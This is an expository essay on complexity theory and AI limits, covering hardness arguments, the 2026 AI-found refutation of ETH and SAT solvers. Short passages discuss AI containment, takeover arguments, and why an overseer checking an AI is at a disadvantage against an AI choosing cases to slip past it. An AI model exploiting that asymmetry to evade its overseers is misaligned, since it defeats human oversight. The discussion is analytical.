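# What computational complexity implies for superhuman planning and deception

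## What a hardness result says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how those needs grow with the size of the input. Its best-known results show that, for thousands of tasks such as routing deliveries and timetabling exams, a method that is fast and exact on every input would settle a famous open question, P versus NP, in a way that almost no specialist expects. For some other tasks, researchers have proved that no such method exists.

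People who argue about artificial intelligence draw on these results in conflicting ways. Some hold that planning, manipulation and prediction are mathematically hard, so even a very capable AI would gain little at them. Others reply that clever shortcuts always overcome this difficulty. Still others argue that if no general method can answer some questions about programs, perhaps nobody can check or contain a powerful AI. Each position applies a theorem about a precisely defined problem to something less precise, and loses much of the theorem's content in doing so.

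### Problems, instances and reductions

In this theory, a *problem* is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an *instance* is one of those inputs. For example, "Given a list of exams, the students taking each one and a number of time slots, is there a timetable without clashes?" is a problem, and one university's exams, students and time slots this spring are an instance of it. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer on every instance of its problem.

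Hardness is a property of a whole problem, because any single instance has a fast algorithm that just prints its answer. Theorists therefore measure how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the instance, *n*.

Complexity theorists compare problems using *reductions*. A reduction efficiently translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another that has the same answer. The usual target is 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and asks whether some setting of the variables meets them all. Each condition joins up to three variables with "or", such as "A or not B or C". Exam timetabling translates naturally into 3-SAT, with one variable for each pairing of an exam with a slot. Some conditions require every exam to have a slot, and others forbid two exams with a student in common from sharing one. Conditions that are too long can be split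 using a few extra variables. Anyone with a fast program for 3-SAT would then have a fast program for timetables.

Informal arguments often get the direction of translation backwards. The translation above shows that timetabling is no harder than 3-SAT. Showing that timetabling is hard requires translating 3-SAT *into* timetabling. Richard Karp did this in 1972 for the equivalent problem of colouring a network. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem therefore gives fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

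### From alphabetising to undecidability

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*². Sorting books alphabetically is in P.

NP contains the problems in which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In exam timetabling, for example, finding a timetable without clashes may take a very long time, but checking one takes a single pass through the enrolment lists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the problem as of 2017, Aaronson defends the majority view that they differ.

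PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length. In one game that families play on car journeys, players take turns naming places from a given list. Each name must start with the last letter of the one before, and nobody may repeat a name. A computer can work out whether the first player can force a win by exploring the lines of play one after another, reusing the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. If the alphabet can be arbitrarily large, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

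EXPTIME allows exponential time, with step counts like 2ⁿ. Draughts is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size and no rule cuts the game short. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so no algorithm can judge every position on every board in polynomial time.

*Undecidable* problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm solves them in any amount of time. An everyday example is telling whether a frozen program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Suppose some checker were always right. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs the checker to learn whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and does the opposite. Fed its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so no such checker exists. Anyone can still judge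 many individual programs, such as one without loops, which always stops.

### Worst cases, typical cases and assumptions

An NP-hardness proof establishes *worst-case hardness*, which means that every algorithm is slow on at least some instances. It doesn't show how common those instances are. *Average-case hardness* is a much stronger property, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a cipher that was hard to break for only a few unusual keys would leave most users unprotected.

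An algorithm's worst case can be much slower than its typical case. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, illustrates this with two standard sorting methods. Merge sort never needs much more than *n* log *n* steps to sort *n* items. Quicksort can need *n*², yet it is usually faster in ordinary use. Its speed depends on where its inputs come from, and an attacker who can choose them can force the slow case and tie up a server.

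Complexity bounds are *asymptotic*, which means they describe how the time or memory required grows as inputs grow without bound, ignoring constant factors. The theorem about draughts concerns ever larger boards, so it did not rule out solving the game on the ordinary board. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's group computed that perfect play on that board ends in a draw. Most hardness results are also *conditional*, holding only if an unproved assumption is true, usually P ≠ NP.

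P ≠ NP implies only that NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time, which can still be much less than exponential time. People often read more into the assumption, and *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* treats NP-hard problems as ones that need exponential time. The stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time was called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of it that its AI had found. Anthropic published another refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

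In practice, people tackle hard problems with *heuristics*, methods that often work well but aren't guaranteed to work on every instance. Someone scheduling a meeting can start with the busiest person and fit the others around them. Someone planning errands can order the stops by always choosing the nearest remaining one, then swap pairs of stops as long as the route gets shorter. Refined versions of such methods work very well on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities and is NP-hard. Gwern reports that researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length.

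Some hard problems also become easy when one feature of the instance is small. Suppose a host has invited 1,000 guests, some of whom are feuding, and is willing to drop at most ten so that no feuding pair remains. The general problem is called Vertex Cover and is NP-complete. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten guests from 1,000, which is too many to check. However, at least one guest from each feuding pair has to go, so the host can pick any remaining pair, try dropping each of the two in turn, and repeat. With at most ten removals, this creates at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. The running time grows exponentially with the number of guests the host may drop, but only slowly with the length of the guest list.

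### What a million times more computing buys

Suppose an agent can run 2⁶⁰ steps, roughly 10¹⁸, which would take 36 years on a machine that does a billion a second. Brute force on 3-SAT tries every setting of the variables, and *n* variables have 2ⁿ settings. If each setting takes one step, the agent can handle at most 60 variables. A million is close to 2²⁰, so with a million times as many steps it could handle about 80.

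A better algorithm adds more variables than the millionfold increase in computing, which added 20. Before October 2026, the best proven upper bound for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables was about 1.307ⁿ steps. Setting 1.307ⁿ equal to 2⁶⁰ gives *n* = 60 × ln 2 / ln 1.307, or about 155. The improved method therefore adds 95 variables on the original hardware.

| Cost of the algorithm | Largest *n* with 2⁶⁰ steps | Largest *n* with a million times more |
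|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 60 | 80 |
| 1.307ⁿ | about 155 | about 207 |
| *n*³ | about 1 million | about 100 million |
| *n*² | about 1 billion | about 1 trillion |

People find the argument from complexity persuasive because of the first two rows of the table. But those rows give guarantees only for the worst instance of each size, and solvers do far better on instances from a particular application. Gwern quotes the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, who reported in 2012 that a standard solver had handled a formula with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million conditions, translated from a benchmark about truck deliveries. Nobody could have predicted this from the table, because the solver succeeded by exploiting the formula's structure.

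### Settling for a good answer

Many tasks do not require the best solution, and theorists have studied approximate solutions as closely as exact ones. An algorithm's *approximation ratio* is the fraction or multiple of the best possible value that it guarantees on every instance. How much approximation helps varies enormously from one NP-hard problem to the next.

Among hard problems, packing a suitcase to get the most value under a weight limit is one of the easiest to approximate. An efficient algorithm can guarantee 99% of the best value, or any other percentage short of 100, by rounding the items' values so that few distinct totals remain. Finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another is one of the hardest to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better answer than a single person.

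Between these ends, many problems have a sharp threshold. *Hardness of Approximation* contrasts the travelling salesman problem, where efficient algorithms get very close to the optimum (at least on maps with ordinary distances), with 3-SAT and Set Cover, where beating a certain ratio is as hard as finding the exact optimum. For 3-SAT, the threshold is 7/8. If a coin toss sets each variable, a condition on three different variables fails only when all three land the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so on average the tosses satisfy 7/8 of the conditions. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 in the worst case is NP-hard.

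Max-Cut took much longer to settle. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Assigning each point to a side by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum. It gives each point an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions and uses a technique called semidefinite programming to efficiently turn the arrows so that linked points face as far apart as possible. It then cuts the space with a random plane through the centre and assigns each point to the side on which its arrow lies. When two linked arrows stand at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, while the link counts for (1 − cos θ)/2 in the arrow version of the problem. The first quantity is always at least 0.878 times the second,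 and the ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees.

For decades, the best proved limit on efficient algorithms was higher than 0.878. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives it as 16/17, about 0.941. The case for 0.878 as the limit rested on the *unique games conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point needs one of a fixed set of colours, and every link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules outwards, and starting again with another colour if they clash, as *unique games a three act play* (2010) explains. This method fails once a few rules may be broken. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard even to tell networks in which nearly all the rules can hold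 from networks in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) puts this more loosely, saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version that a computer had checked line by line. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, gives the statement. For any two small error rates ε and δ, there is an efficient translation from 3-SAT into coloured networks. If the formula has a solution, some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, and if it has none, no colouring satisfies more than a fraction δ. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is therefore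 NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems. The same release contains direct proofs that don't use the conjecture. One shows that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Another concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of the feuding guests. A host who keeps dropping both members of any feuding pair still on the list removes at most twice as many people as necessary, and the proof shows that guaranteeing any factor smaller than two is NP-hard.

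Approximation therefore helps with some hard problems but not others, and since October 2026 theorists can say for many more of them how good an approximation can be before finding it becomes hard. These thresholds remain conditional on P ≠ NP, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, remarks that nothing in the release of 6 October brings that question closer to an answer. They also describe the worst case, so an algorithm may do far better than 0.878 on the networks that arise in practice. Approximation is also useful only when a nearly correct answer has some value, as it does for a delivery route 1% too long but not for a password with one wrong character.

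### The argument that complexity caps AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, made the best-known version of the argument in early 2014, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He was attacking the idea of a runaway, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, faster each time. He objected that most interesting problems get disproportionately harder with size. Computational chemists have trillions of times more computing per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but they still can't exactly simulate molecules with more than a few electrons. If designing minds is an *N*² problem, twice the intelligence takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then make a successor 40% better than itself, which could make one 19% better, and so on. Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before, and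 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … comes to exactly 2, so the successors' intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reaches a similar conclusion from the diminishing returns that chess programs get from extra computing. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then after time *T* it reaches about *T* log *T*, barely faster than linear growth. The post says nobody knows whether designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess, and it puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion.

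Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in the 2018 Scientific American article *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that people who push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now, because some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. Keith Adams goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams holds that "hardness" has a technical meaning that can support theorems, while "intelligence" does not, and that hard problems confine any mind, however clever. People could use hard problems to confine AIs on purpose, as cryptographers do, but Adams expects naturally occurring hard problems to confine AIs even if nobody does.

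Gwern fills in the steps that a general version of this reasoning needs. Slightly condensed, they run:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes, NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve a task of that kind only at small sizes.
3. So the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
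5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

None of the three authors accepts every step of the list above, which concludes that AI will change little. Naam, for example, calls the arrival of digital minds a big deal and rejects only the sudden takeoff. William Hertling, also a novelist, replied to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He likened the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough. The list has the same weakness because its conclusion depends on every step.

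### Where it breaks and what is left

The claim that most tasks are hard is the weakest. Theorists have proved that the general problem is hard to solve exactly in the worst case, and Gwern lists ways to settle for less: accepting a small chance of error, aiming for good typical performance, specialising in the data that turn up, or taking an approximate answer. One can also change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly does well enough once someone has painted lines or stuck barcodes on the floor. Naam's own example, protein folding, now supports the claim less well. Simple mathematical models of folding are NP-hard, but AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because evolution kept proteins that fold reliably in a living cell, and these are nothing like a worst-case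 sample of all possible chains.

Myhrvold's refuge has not held up either. As Gwern points out, chess and Go were already hard in the relevant sense, and machines had already won at both. In mathematics, OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 solved 372 major open problems by Fortnow's count. He adds that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it still fails on most hard problems, though mathematicians fail more often.

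Gwern also disputes the step from "only small sizes" to "only slightly larger sizes". Complexity classes ignore constant factors, and better code, special-purpose chips and more spending can multiply an agent's computing power by thousands or millions. This objection is weaker than Gwern makes it sound. A million times more computing power allows instances a thousand times larger if a task takes *n*² steps, but only about 20 more variables if it takes 2ⁿ. Where a task really is exponential for the instances at hand, more hardware will leave the best agent only slightly ahead, though a better algorithm might extend its lead.

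The steps from performance to consequences are weaker. A small advantage can decide a contest. A horse that wins by a nose takes the prize, and a shipping company that saves 1–2% on its routes may owe most of its profit to that saving. Advantages also accumulate. Gwern calculates that a 2016 chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game against the strongest human player would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. And an AI that solved no larger instances than a person does could still run in millions of copies, which is enough to refute the last premise.

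Gwern objects that Naam's arithmetic holds the supply of computing fixed, when a capable AI could acquire more. On Naam's figures, the process also starts with an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team and stops once that intelligence has doubled. The result would be four times as intelligent as the team, which is a strange thing to offer as reassurance.

Scott Aaronson argues, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that if P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to computers, so it isn't evidence of a difference between them. To defeat humanity, robots would need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve arbitrary NP problems. This reply seems decisive to me where the worry is about competition, because hardness theorems bound what anyone can do, while competition depends on who does better.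 It has less force where an AI faces a fixed obstacle, such as an encrypted file, because the encryption is no easier to break when the people who made it are poor at factoring.

Adams's essay treats cryptographic problems and naturally occurring hard problems as the same kind of obstacle. A cryptographer chooses the problem, draws instances from a distribution on which every known attack fails, and makes sure that an approximate solution doesn't help the attacker. The naturally occurring problems Adams names are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem. People find good answers to all three every day, so a box built from them would not be secure.

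What remains of the argument is narrower and still useful. Gwern accepts that complexity theory shows neither humans nor AIs to be omnipotent, which rules out any scenario that quietly assumes an AI can compute whatever it likes. *10 quick takes about AGI* overshoots in the other direction with the claim that the theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI. A reply beneath that very post grants that some ciphers would probably hold against a superintelligence. On everyday tasks the limit is a matter of price: the last fraction of a percent can cost more than everything before it. The author of *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* settles in the comments for calling this a "soft limit", which is about right. (Missing data about the world is a separate limit, and more computation does not lift it.)

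The theorems also apply to an *overseer*, the person or system that checks an AI's behaviour and acts on what it finds. The overseer may even be worse off, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while an overseer who wants a guarantee has to cover every case, including cases the AI has picked.

### Six questions for any hardness claim

We can use six questions to test the claim that an AI could not out-plan a delivery company because the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. The same questions work equally well on claims about elections, ciphers or the containment of an AI.

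- Which problem did someone prove hard? Here it is the shortest round trip through any set of points. The company has traffic, several vans and customers who are out until noon, so its real problem is a different one.
- Which instances does the proof cover? It guarantees that slow cases exist somewhere. Addresses along real roads need not be among them.
- How exact must the answer be? The company would be delighted with a route 1% above the minimum.
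- At what size? A van makes perhaps 150 stops in a day, and exact methods have handled 85,900.
- Who chooses the instance? Customers have no interest in making the route difficult. Someone designing a cipher, or trying to slip something past an inspector, does.
- Does the AI have to solve that problem at all? To beat the company it needs routes shorter than the company's own, or it can move the warehouse.

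## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

P ≠ NP implies only that 3-SAT on *n* variables takes more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant *c* > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Every algorithm known before October 2026 was consistent with it. The fastest, noted in Gaspers's *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2019), was a randomized algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps. This equals 2^(0.386n), so decades of work had reduced the exponent from *n* to 0.386*n*, which is still proportional to *n*.

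In *k*-SAT, each condition may join up to *k* variables. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, brute force becomes nearly optimal as the conditions get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

### What researchers built on it

ETH also let researchers derive lower bounds on how fast the solving time grows for many other hard problems. One example is Vertex Cover, the problem of the host with feuding guests. A standard reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a guest list whose length is proportional to the formula's size. An algorithm that solved Vertex Cover in much less than exponential time would therefore do the same for 3-SAT, contradicting ETH. Reductions that enlarge the instance more give weaker bounds. Another problem is to find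 a round trip that visits every junction of a flat map exactly once. The reduction to this problem squares the size, so ETH gives a bound of about 2^(c√n). Known algorithms match that bound, so anyone who believed ETH could stop looking for much better ones.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) lists more consequences. Finding *k* people in a crowd of *n* who all know one another takes about n^k steps if you try every group, and under ETH no method makes the exponent grow much more slowly than *k*. SETH had consequences even for easy problems, such as finding two people among *n* who have no hobby in common. Checking every pair takes about *n*² comparisons, and under SETH no method is substantially faster once the number of possible hobbies is large enough. *Edit distance cannot be computed in strongly subquadratic time (unless SETH is false)*, by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk,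 proves a similar bound for finding the fewest edits that turn one text into another.

### Two algorithms found by AI

SETH is false. An internal Claude research model found the core of one refuting algorithm on 16 October 2026, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its paper shortly afterwards. Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Both run in time

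2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O stands for an unstated constant multiplier. Divide the exponent by *n* and the result shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed *c*. Theorists call such a running time *subexponential*.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct.

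OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into understanding. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis had just been refuted, agreed to study the proof with Ryan Williams. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version within two days, aiming for clarity rather than the best bound. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that they developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT.

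### How OpenAI's algorithm works

Kintali's version shows that for any fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial factor. Its abstract, which Cook (2026) quotes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, lists four ingredients: "sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". Sparsification splits the 3-SAT formula into many formulas with few conditions each. To bound occurrences, the algorithm then replaces any variable that appears in many conditions with several copies and adds conditions that force the copies to agree, so that each variable appears at most three times.

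The rest relies on counting solutions taking much less computation when a formula's variables split into unconnected groups. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the example of 100 variables in two groups of 50, with no condition linking the groups. One can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts, which requires trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split this way, because their conditions link every large group of variables to the others. OpenAI's algorithm therefore gradually changes the formula into one that does split, and works backwards from there.

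Dias and Lima illustrate the method with a formula that has two conditions, "A or B" and "B or C". Each condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight true-or-false settings of A, B and C, then adding the products, gives the number of solutions, which is five. The formula does not split into independent parts because both conditions contain B.

We now introduce a parameter *T* and, in the second condition only, replace B with the blend (1 − T)B + TC. The score of "X or Y" is X + Y − XY, which also makes sense for blends. When C is 1, the second condition scores 1 for every T, and three settings of A and B satisfy the first, so they contribute 3 to the total. When C is 0, the second condition scores (1 − T)B, and the two settings with B = 1 contribute 1 − T each. The total is 3 + 2(1 − T), or 5 − 2T.

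At *T* = 0, the total is the true count. At *T* = 1, the second condition becomes "C or C", which no longer involves B, so the formula splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in *T*, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at *T* = 1 give the true count at *T* = 0, which is 3 + 2 = 5.

A large formula gives a curve of higher degree, and the algorithm needs more dial positions to pin it down, or more rates of change at each position. No single position cuts every link, either. The algorithm handles the remaining links through summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and goes through every combination of summary values. There are thus three costs to balance:

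- Counting within a group takes twice as long for each variable added to the group.
- Smaller groups need more summaries, and the number of combinations multiplies.
- Using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change, which quickly becomes expensive.

The best balance OpenAI's model found uses about √log n / (log log n)² groups. Each group's share of the variables therefore shrinks as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH. This version gives the exponent in the Lean proof. An appendix to OpenAI's paper removes one log log n factor by a different method, combining small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network of tables. It repeatedly rewrites the links between tables as sums of simpler terms and merges groups of tables.

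### How slowly the bound helps

The improvement over brute force depends on √log *n*, which doubles only when *n* is raised to the fourth power. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent compares with brute force's *n* as follows.

| Number of variables *n* | Exponent in the new bound |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00*n* |
| 1 million | 0.97*n* |
| 1 billion | 0.90*n* |
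| 10⁸⁰ (roughly the atoms in the observable universe) | 0.49*n* |
| 2^131071 | 0.05*n* |

For 16 to 65,536 variables, the formula gives no gain. It falls below the older randomised algorithm's 0.386*n* only at about 10¹⁶⁸ variables.

A hidden constant of 1 is also a very generous assumption. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, Dias and Lima calculated that a constant of 2 would put the crossover with brute force at about 10³² variables, and a constant of 3 at about 10¹²⁶. They then traced the actual constant through the proof for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 conditions per variable, a standard source of difficult instances, and found that it was about 600,000. For those formulas, the proof guarantees no gain over brute force until the number of variables has more than 500 billion binary digits.

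Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined what the algorithm does at different input sizes. Below a certain size, it tries every setting of the variables. For the version that attains the main bound, that threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses (a clause is one of the formula's conditions), a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on every input that could fit in any computer. Above the threshold it does something else, but the proof doesn't guarantee a gain until the input is much larger still.

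Better engineering helps only to a limited extent. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) reworks Anthropic's algorithm for formulas with as many conditions as variables, lowering the size at which it could overtake the best earlier methods from 2^33858 conditions to about 2^420. Majdoddin also proves, in a simplified model of the computation required, that for 3-SAT in general no algorithm using this kind of recursion can gain an advantage below about 2^6000 variables.

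Researchers had relied on ETH for 27 years when it was refuted in October 2026. The refutation removed the basis for arguments that cited ETH as a limit on what an AI could compute, but it did not make any real formula quicker to solve or any actual task easier.

### What changed and what did not

P versus NP remains open because the new algorithm's running time, 2^(n log log n / √log n), still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that some, including Vertex Cover, do inherit a subexponential algorithm. A formula for the feuding guests needs only about one variable per guest.

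The new algorithms don't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Writing each city's place in the tour as a binary number takes about log *n* variables per city, or *n* log *n* for all *n* cities. With that many variables, the exponent in the new bound is about *n* √log *n* log log *n*, which is worse than the roughly 2ⁿ steps of an older method. Subset sum, which asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to an exact total, isn't sped up either. Its record is still about 2^(n/2) steps, because in the hard cases the numbers are long and a formula that carries out the addition needs on the order of *n*² variables. The new algorithms are also far too slow to give a subexponential algorithm for everything in NP, which Fortnow notes would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, with an exponent that grows more slowly than any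 fixed power of *n*.

The lower bounds that assumed ETH, including one on planning under uncertainty, are no longer supported. They may still be true, since a false assumption can have true consequences. Many hold in slightly weaker form under an older and weaker assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Their *Satisfiability Hypothesis* rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length *L*, for any fixed ε > 0. The refutation doesn't contradict this hypothesis, because the new algorithm's exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other such power. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert the old results. For Vertex Cover, ETH ruled out anything much faster than 2^n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.99). For the round trip on a flat map, the bound changes from 2^√n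 to 2^(n^0.49).

The conversion loses some precision because the weaker hypothesis cannot distinguish an exponent of *n* from one of *n* log *n*. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) observes that whether many algorithms are optimal is again an open question, and that theorists disagree about whether the weaker hypothesis is a reasonable replacement.

How far to trust the replacement depends on why people believed ETH. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Gasarch, 2026) includes a draft from two years earlier, which explains that people believed ETH because many had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed. P ≠ NP had further support, since a polynomial algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, but ETH had no comparable support. Gasarch had made the same assessment of two other conjectures, and Anthropic's AI refuted both in the same month. One was that finding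 three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and the AI found a method that takes n^1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places takes about *n*³ steps, and the AI found a method that takes n^2.9995.

Decades of human failure are weak evidence about what an AI will fail to find, if the AI is better at finding algorithms. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rests largely on the same kind of evidence, and Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses to fall back on. (Cryptography depends on other assumptions.)

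### Solvers that succeed without a guarantee

Engineers who need to solve large formulas use programs called SAT solvers. Most rely on *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. CDCL searches by guessing, and whenever it reaches a dead end, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a condition to the formula that rules out that combination.

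Suppose a host is choosing among six guests under four rules:

- If Ana and Dev both come, Eva comes ("not Ana or not Dev or Eva").
- If Dev comes, Finn comes ("not Dev or Finn").
- Eva and Finn can't both come ("not Eva or not Finn").
- Ben or Dev must come ("Ben or Dev").

A solver might proceed like this:

1. It guesses that Ana comes, then Ben, then Cleo. So far the rules force nothing else.
2. It guesses that Dev comes. With Ana and Dev both present, the first rule forces Eva to come, and the second forces Finn to come. Following such forced moves is called *unit propagation*.
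3. Eva and Finn are now both coming, which breaks the third rule.
4. The solver traces the conflict back. Combining "not Eva or not Finn" with "not Dev or Finn" gives "not Eva or not Dev". Combining that with the first rule gives "not Ana or not Dev", which the solver adds to its list. Ben and Cleo had nothing to do with the problem.
5. It jumps straight back to the guess about Ana and discards the guesses about Ben and Cleo. The new rule excludes Dev, so the fourth rule forces Ben to come. If the solver now guesses that Cleo and Eva come, the third rule excludes Finn and the list is complete.

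A simpler search would have changed only its last guess, so it could have run into the same clash between Ana and Dev for each of the four combinations of Ben and Cleo. With 40 uninvolved guests in between, there would be about a trillion combinations. The learned rule prevents all these repetitions.

Industrial formulas suit this method because most of their variables depend on a few others. In a formula for a truck schedule, setting "truck 7 is in Leeds at noon" to true rules out every other location for truck 7 at noon. A formula for a computer chip with 100 inputs and a million gates has a variable for every gate, but setting the inputs determines all the rest by unit propagation. That leaves at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases instead of 2^1,000,000. This is still too many to try, but conflicts often involve only a few neighbouring gates, so the solver learns short rules that each exclude an enormous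 number of cases. Solvers also concentrate on variables involved in recent conflicts, and restart often while keeping the rules they have learned. These techniques let them handle formulas like the one with 926,857 variables that Rintanen reported.

A SAT solver takes exponential time in the worst case, but engineers have no theorem for predicting which large formulas it will finish, so they find out by running it. An AI agent can run the same software, so 3-SAT's hardness alone is a poor guide to which schedules or designs the agent can work out. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will beat CDCL in practice.

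Even some small formulas are too hard for these solvers. Random formulas with about 4.26 conditions per variable can be out of reach for a CDCL solver at several hundred variables, because they have no structure for it to exploit. Another example is the claim that *n* + 1 guests can each have their own chair when there are only *n* chairs. This is obviously impossible, but basic CDCL has to prove it by combining conditions in pairs, as in step 4. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that every such proof is exponentially long. His theorem does not depend on ETH, or even on P ≠ NP, so the discoveries of October 2026 do not affect it.

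## Two impossibility proofs about AI: learning human-like thought and containing a superintelligence

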